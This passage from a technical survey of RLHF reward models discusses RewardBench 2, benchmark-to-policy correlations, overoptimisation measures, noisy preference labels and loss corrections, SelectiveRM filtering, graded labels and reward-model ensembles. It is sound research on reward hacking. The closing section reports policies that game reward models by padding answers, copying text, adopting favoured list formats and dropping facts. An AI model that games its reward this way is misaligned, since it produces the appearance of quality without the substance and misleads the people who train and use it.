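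In three of the nine pairings, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate in three others and less elaborate in the remaining three. A reward model that scores answers only by how elaborate they are would get three pairings right, three wrong and, on average, half of the rest right, for a score of 50%. A model that favors the correct answer when the styles match, but the more elaborate answer when they differ, would get six of the nine right, or 67%.

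### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) rebuilt the benchmark with new prompts and harder comparisons. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The team checked the prompts against 20 common language model evaluations and found no overlap. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on these.

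| Domain | Prompts | What the better answer does | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | code, then people |
| Maths | 183 | gets the right result | majority vote among sampled answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as a written policy requires | GPT-4o with rubrics, then people |
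| Focus | 495 | answers the actual question, while the others answer an altered one | by construction |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several equally correct answers | people |

The Ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the spread were larger than the gap, training would favour red over green more strongly than correct answers over wrong ones.

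Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Much of the drop could come from the format, since a model must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Its errors probably cluster on hard prompts, which would make the drop smaller. The lower scores therefore don't show that reward models are worse than people had thought, but they leave room to tell good ones apart.

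Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the paper's 2025 results with an average of 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The hardest domain was following precise instructions, where the leader scored 66.3%. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show which scorers are best in late 2026. Despite its high average, the leading Skywork model had a large specific bias. In Fein and colleagues' test, it lost 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

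Some evidence suggests that developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, whose scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated more closely than those of other developers' models. They suspect that some outside models had overfitted to the original. This evidence is suggestive at best, because outside models also vary more in architecture and training data, which would weaken the correlation anyway. New prompts are only a temporary fix, since a published benchmark can leak into training data. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, but they can replace the human half of their benchmark with fresh votes at any time.

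### When the top scorer trains the worst policy

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-$n$ performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven standard evaluations, and the benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is not very surprising, because picking the best of 16 is nearly the same task as picking the best of four, which is what the benchmark tests. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice hardly mattered.

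The results are different for PPO. They trained 17 policies, all starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from AllenAI with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. That starting model averages 54.1 on the nine tasks they used to grade the trained policies. The table shows seven of the 17 runs. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two public collections of preference data. The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

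| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
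| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row has the highest benchmark score and best-of-16 result of all 17, but the policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the third row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it improved by 6.1 points.

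The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad by training them on flipped preferences. For the original RewardBench, the correlation over the same 14 runs is −0.81, so Frick and colleagues' negative correlation also appears with a different training algorithm. The correlation with best-of-16 results also weakens without the three models, from 0.92 to 0.66, but stays positive.

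Most of the reversal comes from the choice of starting model for the reward model. The first and last rows of the table used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, and differ only in the starting model. Replacing Tulu with Llama raised the benchmark score by 5 points but lowered the score after PPO by 5.9. With the Tulu data alone, the same replacement raised the benchmark score by 9.4 points and lowered the score after PPO by 3.1. A repeat of the last row with the same listed settings scored 55.8 after PPO instead of 54.5, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the drops of 5.9 and 3.1 points are larger than that.

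Both starting models descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and use the same tokenizer. Sharing a pretrained model wasn't enough here, because the later stages of training had to match too. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

They don't establish why the mismatch hurts. In another of their experiments, reward models slightly favoured text from the model they were built on or its relatives. One possible reason, then, is that a Llama-based reward model might pull a Tulu policy towards sounding like Llama, which earns reward without improving the answers. However, Frick and colleagues' results don't fit a simple rule that related models work better together. A reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family gave them a clearly better Llama policy (1204) than a Skywork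 reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B (1176). Their policies learned from fixed pairs, so perhaps a mismatch matters only when the policy writes new answers during training.

Training prompts may also matter. The reward model trained only on Skywork data started from the same model as the policy, but PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection, and the trained policy scored 58.5. That is 1 to 2 points below comparable runs, a gap small enough that it could be noise.

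Among the nine reward models that matched the policy in both respects and had ordinary labels, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while the PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. So RewardBench 2 can identify a broken reward model, but in this set-up it can't rank the decent ones, because they all produce about equally good policies. Harder training might reveal differences between them. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint they found across several settings, so their results wouldn't show whether a policy peaked early and then collapsed.

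### Judging benchmarks by the overoptimisation they predict

Kim and colleagues asked which way of building a benchmark gives the most useful scores. They worked with mathematics, where correctness can serve as the gold reward and nobody needs to argue about taste. For each of 14 public reward models, they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted gold and proxy reward against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had done. Their degree of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves relative to the area under the gold one:

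$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is the fitted gold curve, $g$ is the fitted proxy curve and $k$ is the end of the measured range. If the proxy curve runs 0.3 above a gold curve with an average height of 0.6, $\gamma$ is 0.5. Measuring $\gamma$ requires generating over 500,000 answers per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts $\gamma$ with less computation would be valuable.

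Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs on the same problems. The table lists some of them, with the share of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models that each explained ($r^2$) for answers from two policies.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Item counts as right if | MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, by a person | one, by GPT-4 without RLHF | the correct one wins | 0.03 | 0.01 |
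| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, by GPT-4 without RLHF | the correct one wins | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, by a random model | the correct one wins | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| one in three styles | one in three styles | average over nine pairings | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| three, by random models | three, by random models | average over nine pairings | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| three, by random models | three, by random models | every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

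The first row uses the design of RewardBench's maths section, and its scores explain almost none of the variation in policy quality. The human solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, and the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can do well or badly by reacting to length. The fourth row follows RM-Bench, which restyles a single answer. This gives less variety than collecting answers from different models, and presumably fewer kinds of mistake. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper by largely the same group, reported that comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones tracks policy quality much better than RewardBench does.

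The strictest scoring rule probably does best because it resembles best-of-$n$. A single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to fail the item or spoil best-of-$n$, whereas averaging over nine pairings dilutes its effect.

That resemblance also makes some of the results less impressive. Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ from best-of-$n$ on a standard set of 500 maths problems, so a strong relation between $\gamma$ and best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems was almost guaranteed. The relation between $\gamma$ and PPO results ($r^2$ above 0.7) is better evidence that $\gamma$ predicts the quality of the trained model.

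They also report that the designs most closely tied to $\gamma$ predicted PPO results a little worse than some others, with an $r^2$ of 0.74 against 0.83. They take this as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With 14 reward models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is thinner outside mathematics. In a test with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, Kim and colleagues' benchmark design predicted results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety prompts, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome, while Kim and colleagues' design had a positive rank correlation of just over 0.6. Its $r^2$ on safety wasn't significant, which they attribute to the instability of GPT-4o-mini, the model that graded the outcome.

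### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies learn best from moderately accurate reward models. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and saved versions at many points during training. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from below chance to about 70% for the other two. They trained three small T5 language models against these versions with PPO. On every task, the best policy came from a reward model of middling accuracy.

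The result is weaker than it sounds because three other reward models graded the policies, and their accuracies (70%, 78% and 71%) were barely higher than those of the best reward models used for training. A policy may therefore have scored worse only because the graders made errors. A selection effect also weakens the result. If 20 reward models were equally good for training and chance decided which one produced the top policy, the most accurate would do so only 5% of the time, and the top policy would usually come from a reward model ranked somewhere in the middle on accuracy.

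Chen and colleagues blame overfitting but don't test that explanation. Reward variance may explain part of the pattern. Razin and colleagues showed that it can matter as much as accuracy. The reward models that produced the best language models gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward models for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that accuracy helps, though the paper is sometimes cited for the same paradox. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. They measured policy quality as the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy, divided by the gain from training on the gold reward directly. Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and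 0.64 for PPO. These correlations may well be higher than they would be in practice, because the ten reward models differ only in random label noise. Real ones also differ in starting model and in bias, and Malik and colleagues' runs show how much the starting model can matter.

Calibration error, by contrast, was almost unrelated to policy quality. Testing reward models on answers from the model that would later be trained didn't consistently improve predictions either, which is surprising given how often people blame failures on unfamiliar answers. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two improved predictions slightly.

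Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy ought to predict in the simplest case, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. They solve this numerically, but it has a neat closed form. Take two random answers. Their difference in gold reward and their difference in proxy reward are jointly normal with some correlation $\rho$, and they have the same sign with probability $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$. That probability is the accuracy $a$. On average, each point of proxy reward then brings $\rho^2$ points of gold reward, so

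$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}} = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

About 90% of the gain is real at 90% accuracy, 50% at 75% accuracy, and 10% at 60% accuracy. If reward models behaved this way, accuracy would be all one needed to know about them.

The best-of-$n$ experiments don't follow the formula closely. With one reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as $n$ increased. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Independent normal noise would only have slowed the rise in gold reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so these proxies must have had errors of another kind. Accuracy doesn't distinguish those errors from harmless ones.

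## Training experiments on noisy labels and uncertain scores

Some of a reward model's errors come from wrong labels in its training data. A wrong label can be a random mistake or can reflect a taste many annotators share, and most of the remedies researchers have tried work well only against random mistakes.

### How noisy preference data are

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of suspicious labels in five public datasets:

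| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They flagged samples with Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that sample. Suppose the classifier gives answers labelled "bad" an average 70% chance of being bad. If it gives an answer labelled "good" a 75% chance of being bad, Cleanlab counts that label as suspect because 75% is above the average for the "bad" group.

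A flag therefore means that a classifier disagrees with a label, and the classifier may be wrong. A classifier that cannot predict the labels at all makes the same predictions for both groups and flags roughly half of the samples. SHP's 48% is close to half, so it may be due more to the classifier than to the annotators.

The format of the labels probably inflates the two high figures as well. Pan and colleagues' classifiers rate one answer at a time, but HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. Its public training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that each preferred answer became a "good" sample and each rejected one a "bad" sample. An excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would then be labelled "bad". If the two answers in each pair had independent quality and annotators always chose the better one, someone who knew an answer's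 exact quality but not its rival's would still guess 25% of these labels wrong.

Another experiment helps check the 39% figure. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on the helpfulness part of the same data. The models' accuracy on held-out labels ranged from 66.7% for the smallest to 71.5% for the largest. If annotators had flipped 39% of the labels at random, no model could have scored above 61%.

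Agreement between annotators gives lower estimates of the label error rate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* puts typical agreement at 60 to 75%. If every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $\rho$, two annotators agree with probability $1 - 2\rho(1-\rho)$. Agreement of 60% then corresponds to an error rate of 28%, and agreement of 75% to an error rate of 15%.

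Many pairs have no single right answer. If 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A, the other 40 haven't made a mistake, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the correct score gap of 0.41 only if their votes are included. Deleting those votes as noise leaves a unanimous sample, for which the best-fitting gap is infinite. In RLHF, a wider gap has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty, so treating disagreement as error pushes the policy further toward the majority answer on questions that divide people.

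A low flag rate doesn't prove that labels are right, either. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 has a consistent bias, a classifier can learn it, and Cleanlab would not flag the affected labels.

### Why more data cures only random errors

Suppose that in half of all pairs the better answer is also the longer one. Each annotator in one group has a 30% chance of mislabeling any given pair. Annotators in a second group are biased toward length, so they are always right when the better answer is longer but pick the longer answer 60% of the time when it is worse. Both groups get 30% of labels wrong. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong when several members of a group label each pair.

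| Labels per pair | Random errors | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 37% |
| very many | 0% | 50% |

More labels make the second group's verdicts worse, because the majority reliably picks the wrong answer when the better one is shorter. A reward model is usually trained on only one label per pair, but it behaves much like a majority vote because it pools labels from similar pairs.

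Random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. If annotators flip a share $\rho$ of labels at random, the more popular answer's lead is multiplied by $1-2\rho$. When the two answers are nearly tied, detecting that lead takes about $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. This fits the noisy-label version of the scaling theorem described earlier, in which noise changes only a constant.

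### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Random flips also compress the scores. If 73% of people prefer an answer and 20% of labels are flipped, only 64% of the labels favour it, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.57. One can undo this by changing the loss. Write $z$ for the reward of the answer labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other, and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the usual loss. As Pan and colleagues show, training on noisy labels minimises a mixture of the loss for the true label, with weight $1-\rho$, and the loss for the wrong one, with weight $\rho$. We therefore look for a new loss $\tilde\ell$ for which the mixture equals the clean loss:

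$$(1-\rho)\,\tilde\ell(z) + \rho\,\tilde\ell(-z) = \ell(z)$$

The same equation must hold with $z$ and $-z$ exchanged. Solving the two together gives

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(z) - \rho\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\rho}$$

For a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, the ordinary losses are $\ell(1) = 0.313$ and $\ell(-1) = 1.313$. The corrected loss is $(0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313)/0.6 \approx -0.02$ if the label favours the higher-scoring answer and about 1.65 if it doesn't. The average with weights 80% and 20% is 0.313, which matches $\ell(1)$ as intended.

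The negative value is a warning. Since $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$, the corrected loss is just the ordinary loss minus a bonus for a wide margin:

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,z$$

At 20% noise, the bonus is a third of a point for each point of margin, with no upper limit. Flipped labels offset this bonus on average. But each pair has only one label in training, right or wrong, so a large network can memorise that label and keep lowering its loss by widening the margin.

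A second problem is that the correction needs an accurate $\rho$. If a share $p$ of labels favours an answer, the corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference rate of $(p-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. With $p = 70\%$ and $\rho = 20\%$, this rate is 83%, so a developer who mistakes real disagreement for noise nearly doubles the score gap, from 0.85 to 1.61. If $p$ is above 80%, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

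The correction does harm with the annotators who prefer longer answers. When the better answer is shorter, 40% of their labels favour it. If a developer correctly measures these annotators' overall error rate and sets $\rho = 30\%$, the corrected preference rate for the better answer is $(0.4-0.3)/0.4 = 25\%$. The correction therefore makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

A safer variant, forward correction, applies the flip rate to the predicted probability instead. It uses the loss $-\log\big((1-\rho)\,\sigma(z) + \rho\,\sigma(-z)\big)$, which is 0.45 in the example. The loss can't be negative, and at 20% noise it never exceeds 1.61 for a single pair, so a few bad labels can't dominate training. Forward correction still assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair.

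In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH data with labels flipped either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. They used DPO-style training, so the scores are a policy's implicit rewards and there is no separate reward model. One of the methods they compared, Dr.DPO, explicitly allows for noisy labels, but under length-dependent flips its accuracy fell below that of plain DPO once the flip rate reached 20%.

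GAPO, the paper's own method, does not model the noise. For each batch, it slightly shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average preference margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink the most. Its performance declined gradually under both kinds of flips, and it had the highest accuracy. Flipped labels were more common among the pairs with the lowest weights than in the data overall.

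With 20% random label flips on UltraFeedback, Dr.DPO did almost as well as GAPO. Policies based on Mistral 7B had length-controlled win rates of 27.8% with GAPO, 27.4% with Dr.DPO and 25.1% with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. Without added noise, GAPO and SimPO averaged 34.5% and 31.4% over three further training seeds, so the flips lowered both win rates by more than 6 points. GAPO led SimPO by about 3 points with or without the flips, which suggests that in this setting it trains a better policy but is no more robust to random noise.

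### Filtering and relabelling

Developers can remove bad pairs or replace their labels instead of changing the loss. Networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so many filters flag pairs that still have a high loss after some training as possibly mislabelled. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from.

Pairs that break a general pattern may be the most valuable kind. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found that reward models generalise a preference for long, compliant answers but have to memorise the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. A filter that drops high-loss pairs would tend to remove those cases and strengthen the reward model's length bias.

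Relabelling avoids this if the new labels are better than the old. The largest public effort is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them in two stages. It used human supervision for quality and language-model judges under human guidance for scale. The reward models trained on the curated pairs ranged from 0.6B to 8B parameters. The 8B model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks used, and the 1.7B model beat the best earlier 70B model on average.

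These gains are large for such small models and are good evidence that careful curation can substitute for size on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that curation improves the policies trained on these models' rewards, since the reward model with the best benchmark score in Malik and colleagues' tests produced one of the worst policies. Using judges to relabel millions of pairs also replaces scattered human errors with the judges' own consistent preferences. In Fein and colleagues' tests, three of these Skywork models still heavily penalised correct answers that express doubt. That doesn't prove that the judges caused the penalty, but cleaning on this scale did not prevent it.

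### Filtering by optimal transport

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, picks out labels to ignore while the reward model trains. It assumes that similar answers should get similar scores, so a label that contradicts those of similar answers is probably wrong.

In each step, the method takes a batch of $N$ answers with labels $r_i$. A frozen language model turns each answer into a vector $z_i$, and the reward model predicts scores $\hat r_i$. The method then computes what it would cost to match the label of answer $i$ with the prediction for answer $j$:

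$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

SelectiveRM assigns labels to predictions with optimal transport, a standard technique for matching two sets with the smallest total mismatch. A pair's mismatch is small if the two answers are similar and the prediction fits the label. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$, leaves out the labels with the largest mismatch and trains on the rest. Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate.

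A reward model might give each of three nearly identical answers an 80% probability of being good, when their labels are good, good and bad. The usual cross-entropy loss is then 0.22 for each "good" label and 1.61 for the "bad" one. Training on all three labels pulls the prediction down towards 67%. With $\kappa = 2/3$, the "bad" label drops out and the prediction rises towards 100%. This is right if the "bad" label was a mistake, but wrong if a third of people dislike such answers.

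To test the method, Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with the lowest flag rates, reduced the labels to good and bad, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained small networks on top of a frozen reward model. The table gives the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the predictions explained ($R^2$).

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
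|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE, which estimates noise separately for each sample | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Transport that matches every label | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| SelectiveRM without the similarity term | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

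SelectiveRM performs best in every comparison, though its lead over ILDE is small. Removing the similarity term lowers performance less than forcing the method to match every label, so most of the benefit comes from letting the method discard labels.

These numbers may overstate how much any of the methods improves a reward model's ranking of answers. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a model trained on the ordinary loss learns to predict 80% where the truth is 100%, and 20% where it is 0%. This compression produces a mean squared error of 0.04 even if the model ranks every answer perfectly. SelectiveRM reduced the error by between 0.013 and 0.032 compared with the ordinary loss, so in principle its entire improvement could come from undoing the compression. That is unlikely, though, because forward correction is designed to undo the compression and reduced the error by at most 0.006.

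Training a policy is a better test, especially with GRPO, whose normalisation removes changes in the scale of the rewards. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B for 20 steps and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether their answers to jailbreak prompts were safe. Replacing the ordinary loss with SelectiveRM raised Qwen's share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT and from 65.8% to 68.4% on DAN. Llama gained between 1 and 4 points. All six scores improved, but Qwen's HarmBench gain is only about 1.3 standard errors if one treats the two sets of 2,000 answers as independent. Twenty steps are also too few to show whether the policy would eventually exploit the reward model.

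Pan and colleagues also prove that the method minimises an upper bound on the error against clean labels, but the bound covers only the samples that the method keeps. It also requires the loss to be bounded and to satisfy the triangle inequality, and the cross-entropy loss in their experiments meets neither condition.

The paper motivates its method by arguing that real noise varies from answer to answer, yet the flip rates in its experiments depend at most on whether the label is good or bad. It acknowledges that the method may fail when noise resembles a genuine pattern. For example, if most annotators overrate long answers, the labels of similar long answers will agree with one another, and the method will discard the few correct ones.

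### Graded labels

An annotator who calls one answer "slightly better" is less certain than one who calls it "significantly better", and more likely to change their mind on another day. These grades therefore indicate how noisy each label is, but the plain Bradley-Terry loss does not use them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to include them. The table applies each one to a pair labelled "significantly better" with a current score gap of 1.

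| Loss | Treatment of "significantly better" | Loss at a gap of 1 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | 0.31 | infinite |
| Margin (Llama 2) | subtracts 3 from the gap | 2.13 | infinite |
| Scaled (HelpSteer2) | multiplies the loss by 3 | 0.94 | infinite |
| Soft label | aims for a 95% preference | 0.36 | 2.94 |

Of these methods, only soft labels limit how far apart two scores should be. For the weakest grade, "negligibly better", a typical target is 65%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62. But a developer has to choose the targets, margins and multipliers by hand, and choose them again if the scale changes.

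Afsharrad and colleagues learn the meaning of each grade from the data. Their model divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one per grade, with thresholds that training adjusts together with the reward model. The probability that an annotator gives a certain grade at a score gap of $s$ is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s)$$

where the two $\zeta$s are the ends of that grade's interval. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. At a gap of 1, the model predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, a tie 20%, "slightly worse" 13% and "much worse" 5%. A "slightly better" label then pulls the gap towards 1.25, the middle of its interval. If the current gap is 3, the label pulls the two scores closer together, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss would push them further apart.

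Their second loss replaces the probabilities with a sum of penalties, one for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes are penalised more. (The printed formula for this loss assigns the mildest preference to the same interval as a tie, which must be an indexing error.) Both losses need a regularisation term. Without one, if the reward model fits every grade in the training data, scaling up all scores and thresholds keeps reducing the loss, and training never converges.

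On held-out data, the models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. That criterion is lenient, because on a five-level scale someone who always answered "tie" would get credit for every tie and every slight preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe their losses as competitive with or better than the hand-tuned ones on benchmarks covering chat, reasoning and safety. Learned thresholds are therefore useful mainly because they save tuning. They can't correct a bias that annotators share, since annotators who overrate long answers may well grade those answers "significantly better".

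### Combining several reward models

Even with perfect labels, a reward model has to guess about answers unlike those in its training data. Several reward models trained separately may guess differently, and their disagreement is a sign that none of the scores deserves much trust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

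These are the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a penalty on the variance. Suppose three reward models score three answers, and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 5.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Padded, overrated by all three | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

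The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because a single model gives it too high a score. The minimum and the variance penalty correct this. All three rules rank the padded answer first because the models give it similarly high scores.

Scores from different reward models must be comparable before they are combined. Preference data don't determine the average score for each prompt, so one model might score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the other models do, and the minimum would then always come from that model. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling all scores quadruples the variance.

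*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles with best-of-$n$ and PPO, using labels from a 7B gold model and flipping 25% of them. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same labels and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. With 44M reward models and best-of-$n$ up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 75% higher than the average single reward model's when labels were noisy, and about 30% higher without noise. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

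With PPO, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

Combining the five members averages out differences in how they generalise from the labels, but not the label flips themselves, because all five saw the same flipped labels. The paper chose a 25% flip rate because annotators disagree about 25% of the time, but this overstates the noise. Two annotators who each independently flip 25% of labels would disagree 37.5% of the time.

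### When all the members make the same mistake

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. If each member's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean has variance

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$, five members reduce the variance to 60% of $s^2$, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. An ensemble of similar models therefore has the same limitation as a large dataset from annotators who share a bias.

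Eisenstein and colleagues tried to make the members of a reward model ensemble less alike. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3B parameters, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

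One study compared two kinds of ensemble, each made of five reward models. In pretraining ensembles, the models had different pretraining seeds. In fine-tuning ensembles, they shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds. Human annotators had labelled the preferences for two of the tasks, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. On the Reddit task, with 3B reward models and best-of-$n$, the chosen summaries beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for the pretraining ensemble. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries. In reinforcement learning, single reward models led to overoptimisation most often and pretraining ensembles least often.

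Grading by PaLM 2, a separately trained judge, showed more overoptimisation than grading by the larger reward model. This supports the earlier concern that a gold model can share errors with the proxy it grades.

Using the mean, median or minimum made little difference in these experiments, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The more cautious rules had a slight edge only with smaller reward models on the summaries. That probably explains the apparent conflict with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, in which the mean failed with 44M reward models and a quarter of the labels flipped. The more cautious rules seem to help when individual ensemble members are bad enough to make large errors.

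Pretraining ensembles still allowed several forms of reward hacking. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data used a certain list format. After training with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers used it, and the same happened after training with any one of three of the ensemble's five members. In the summarization task, summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

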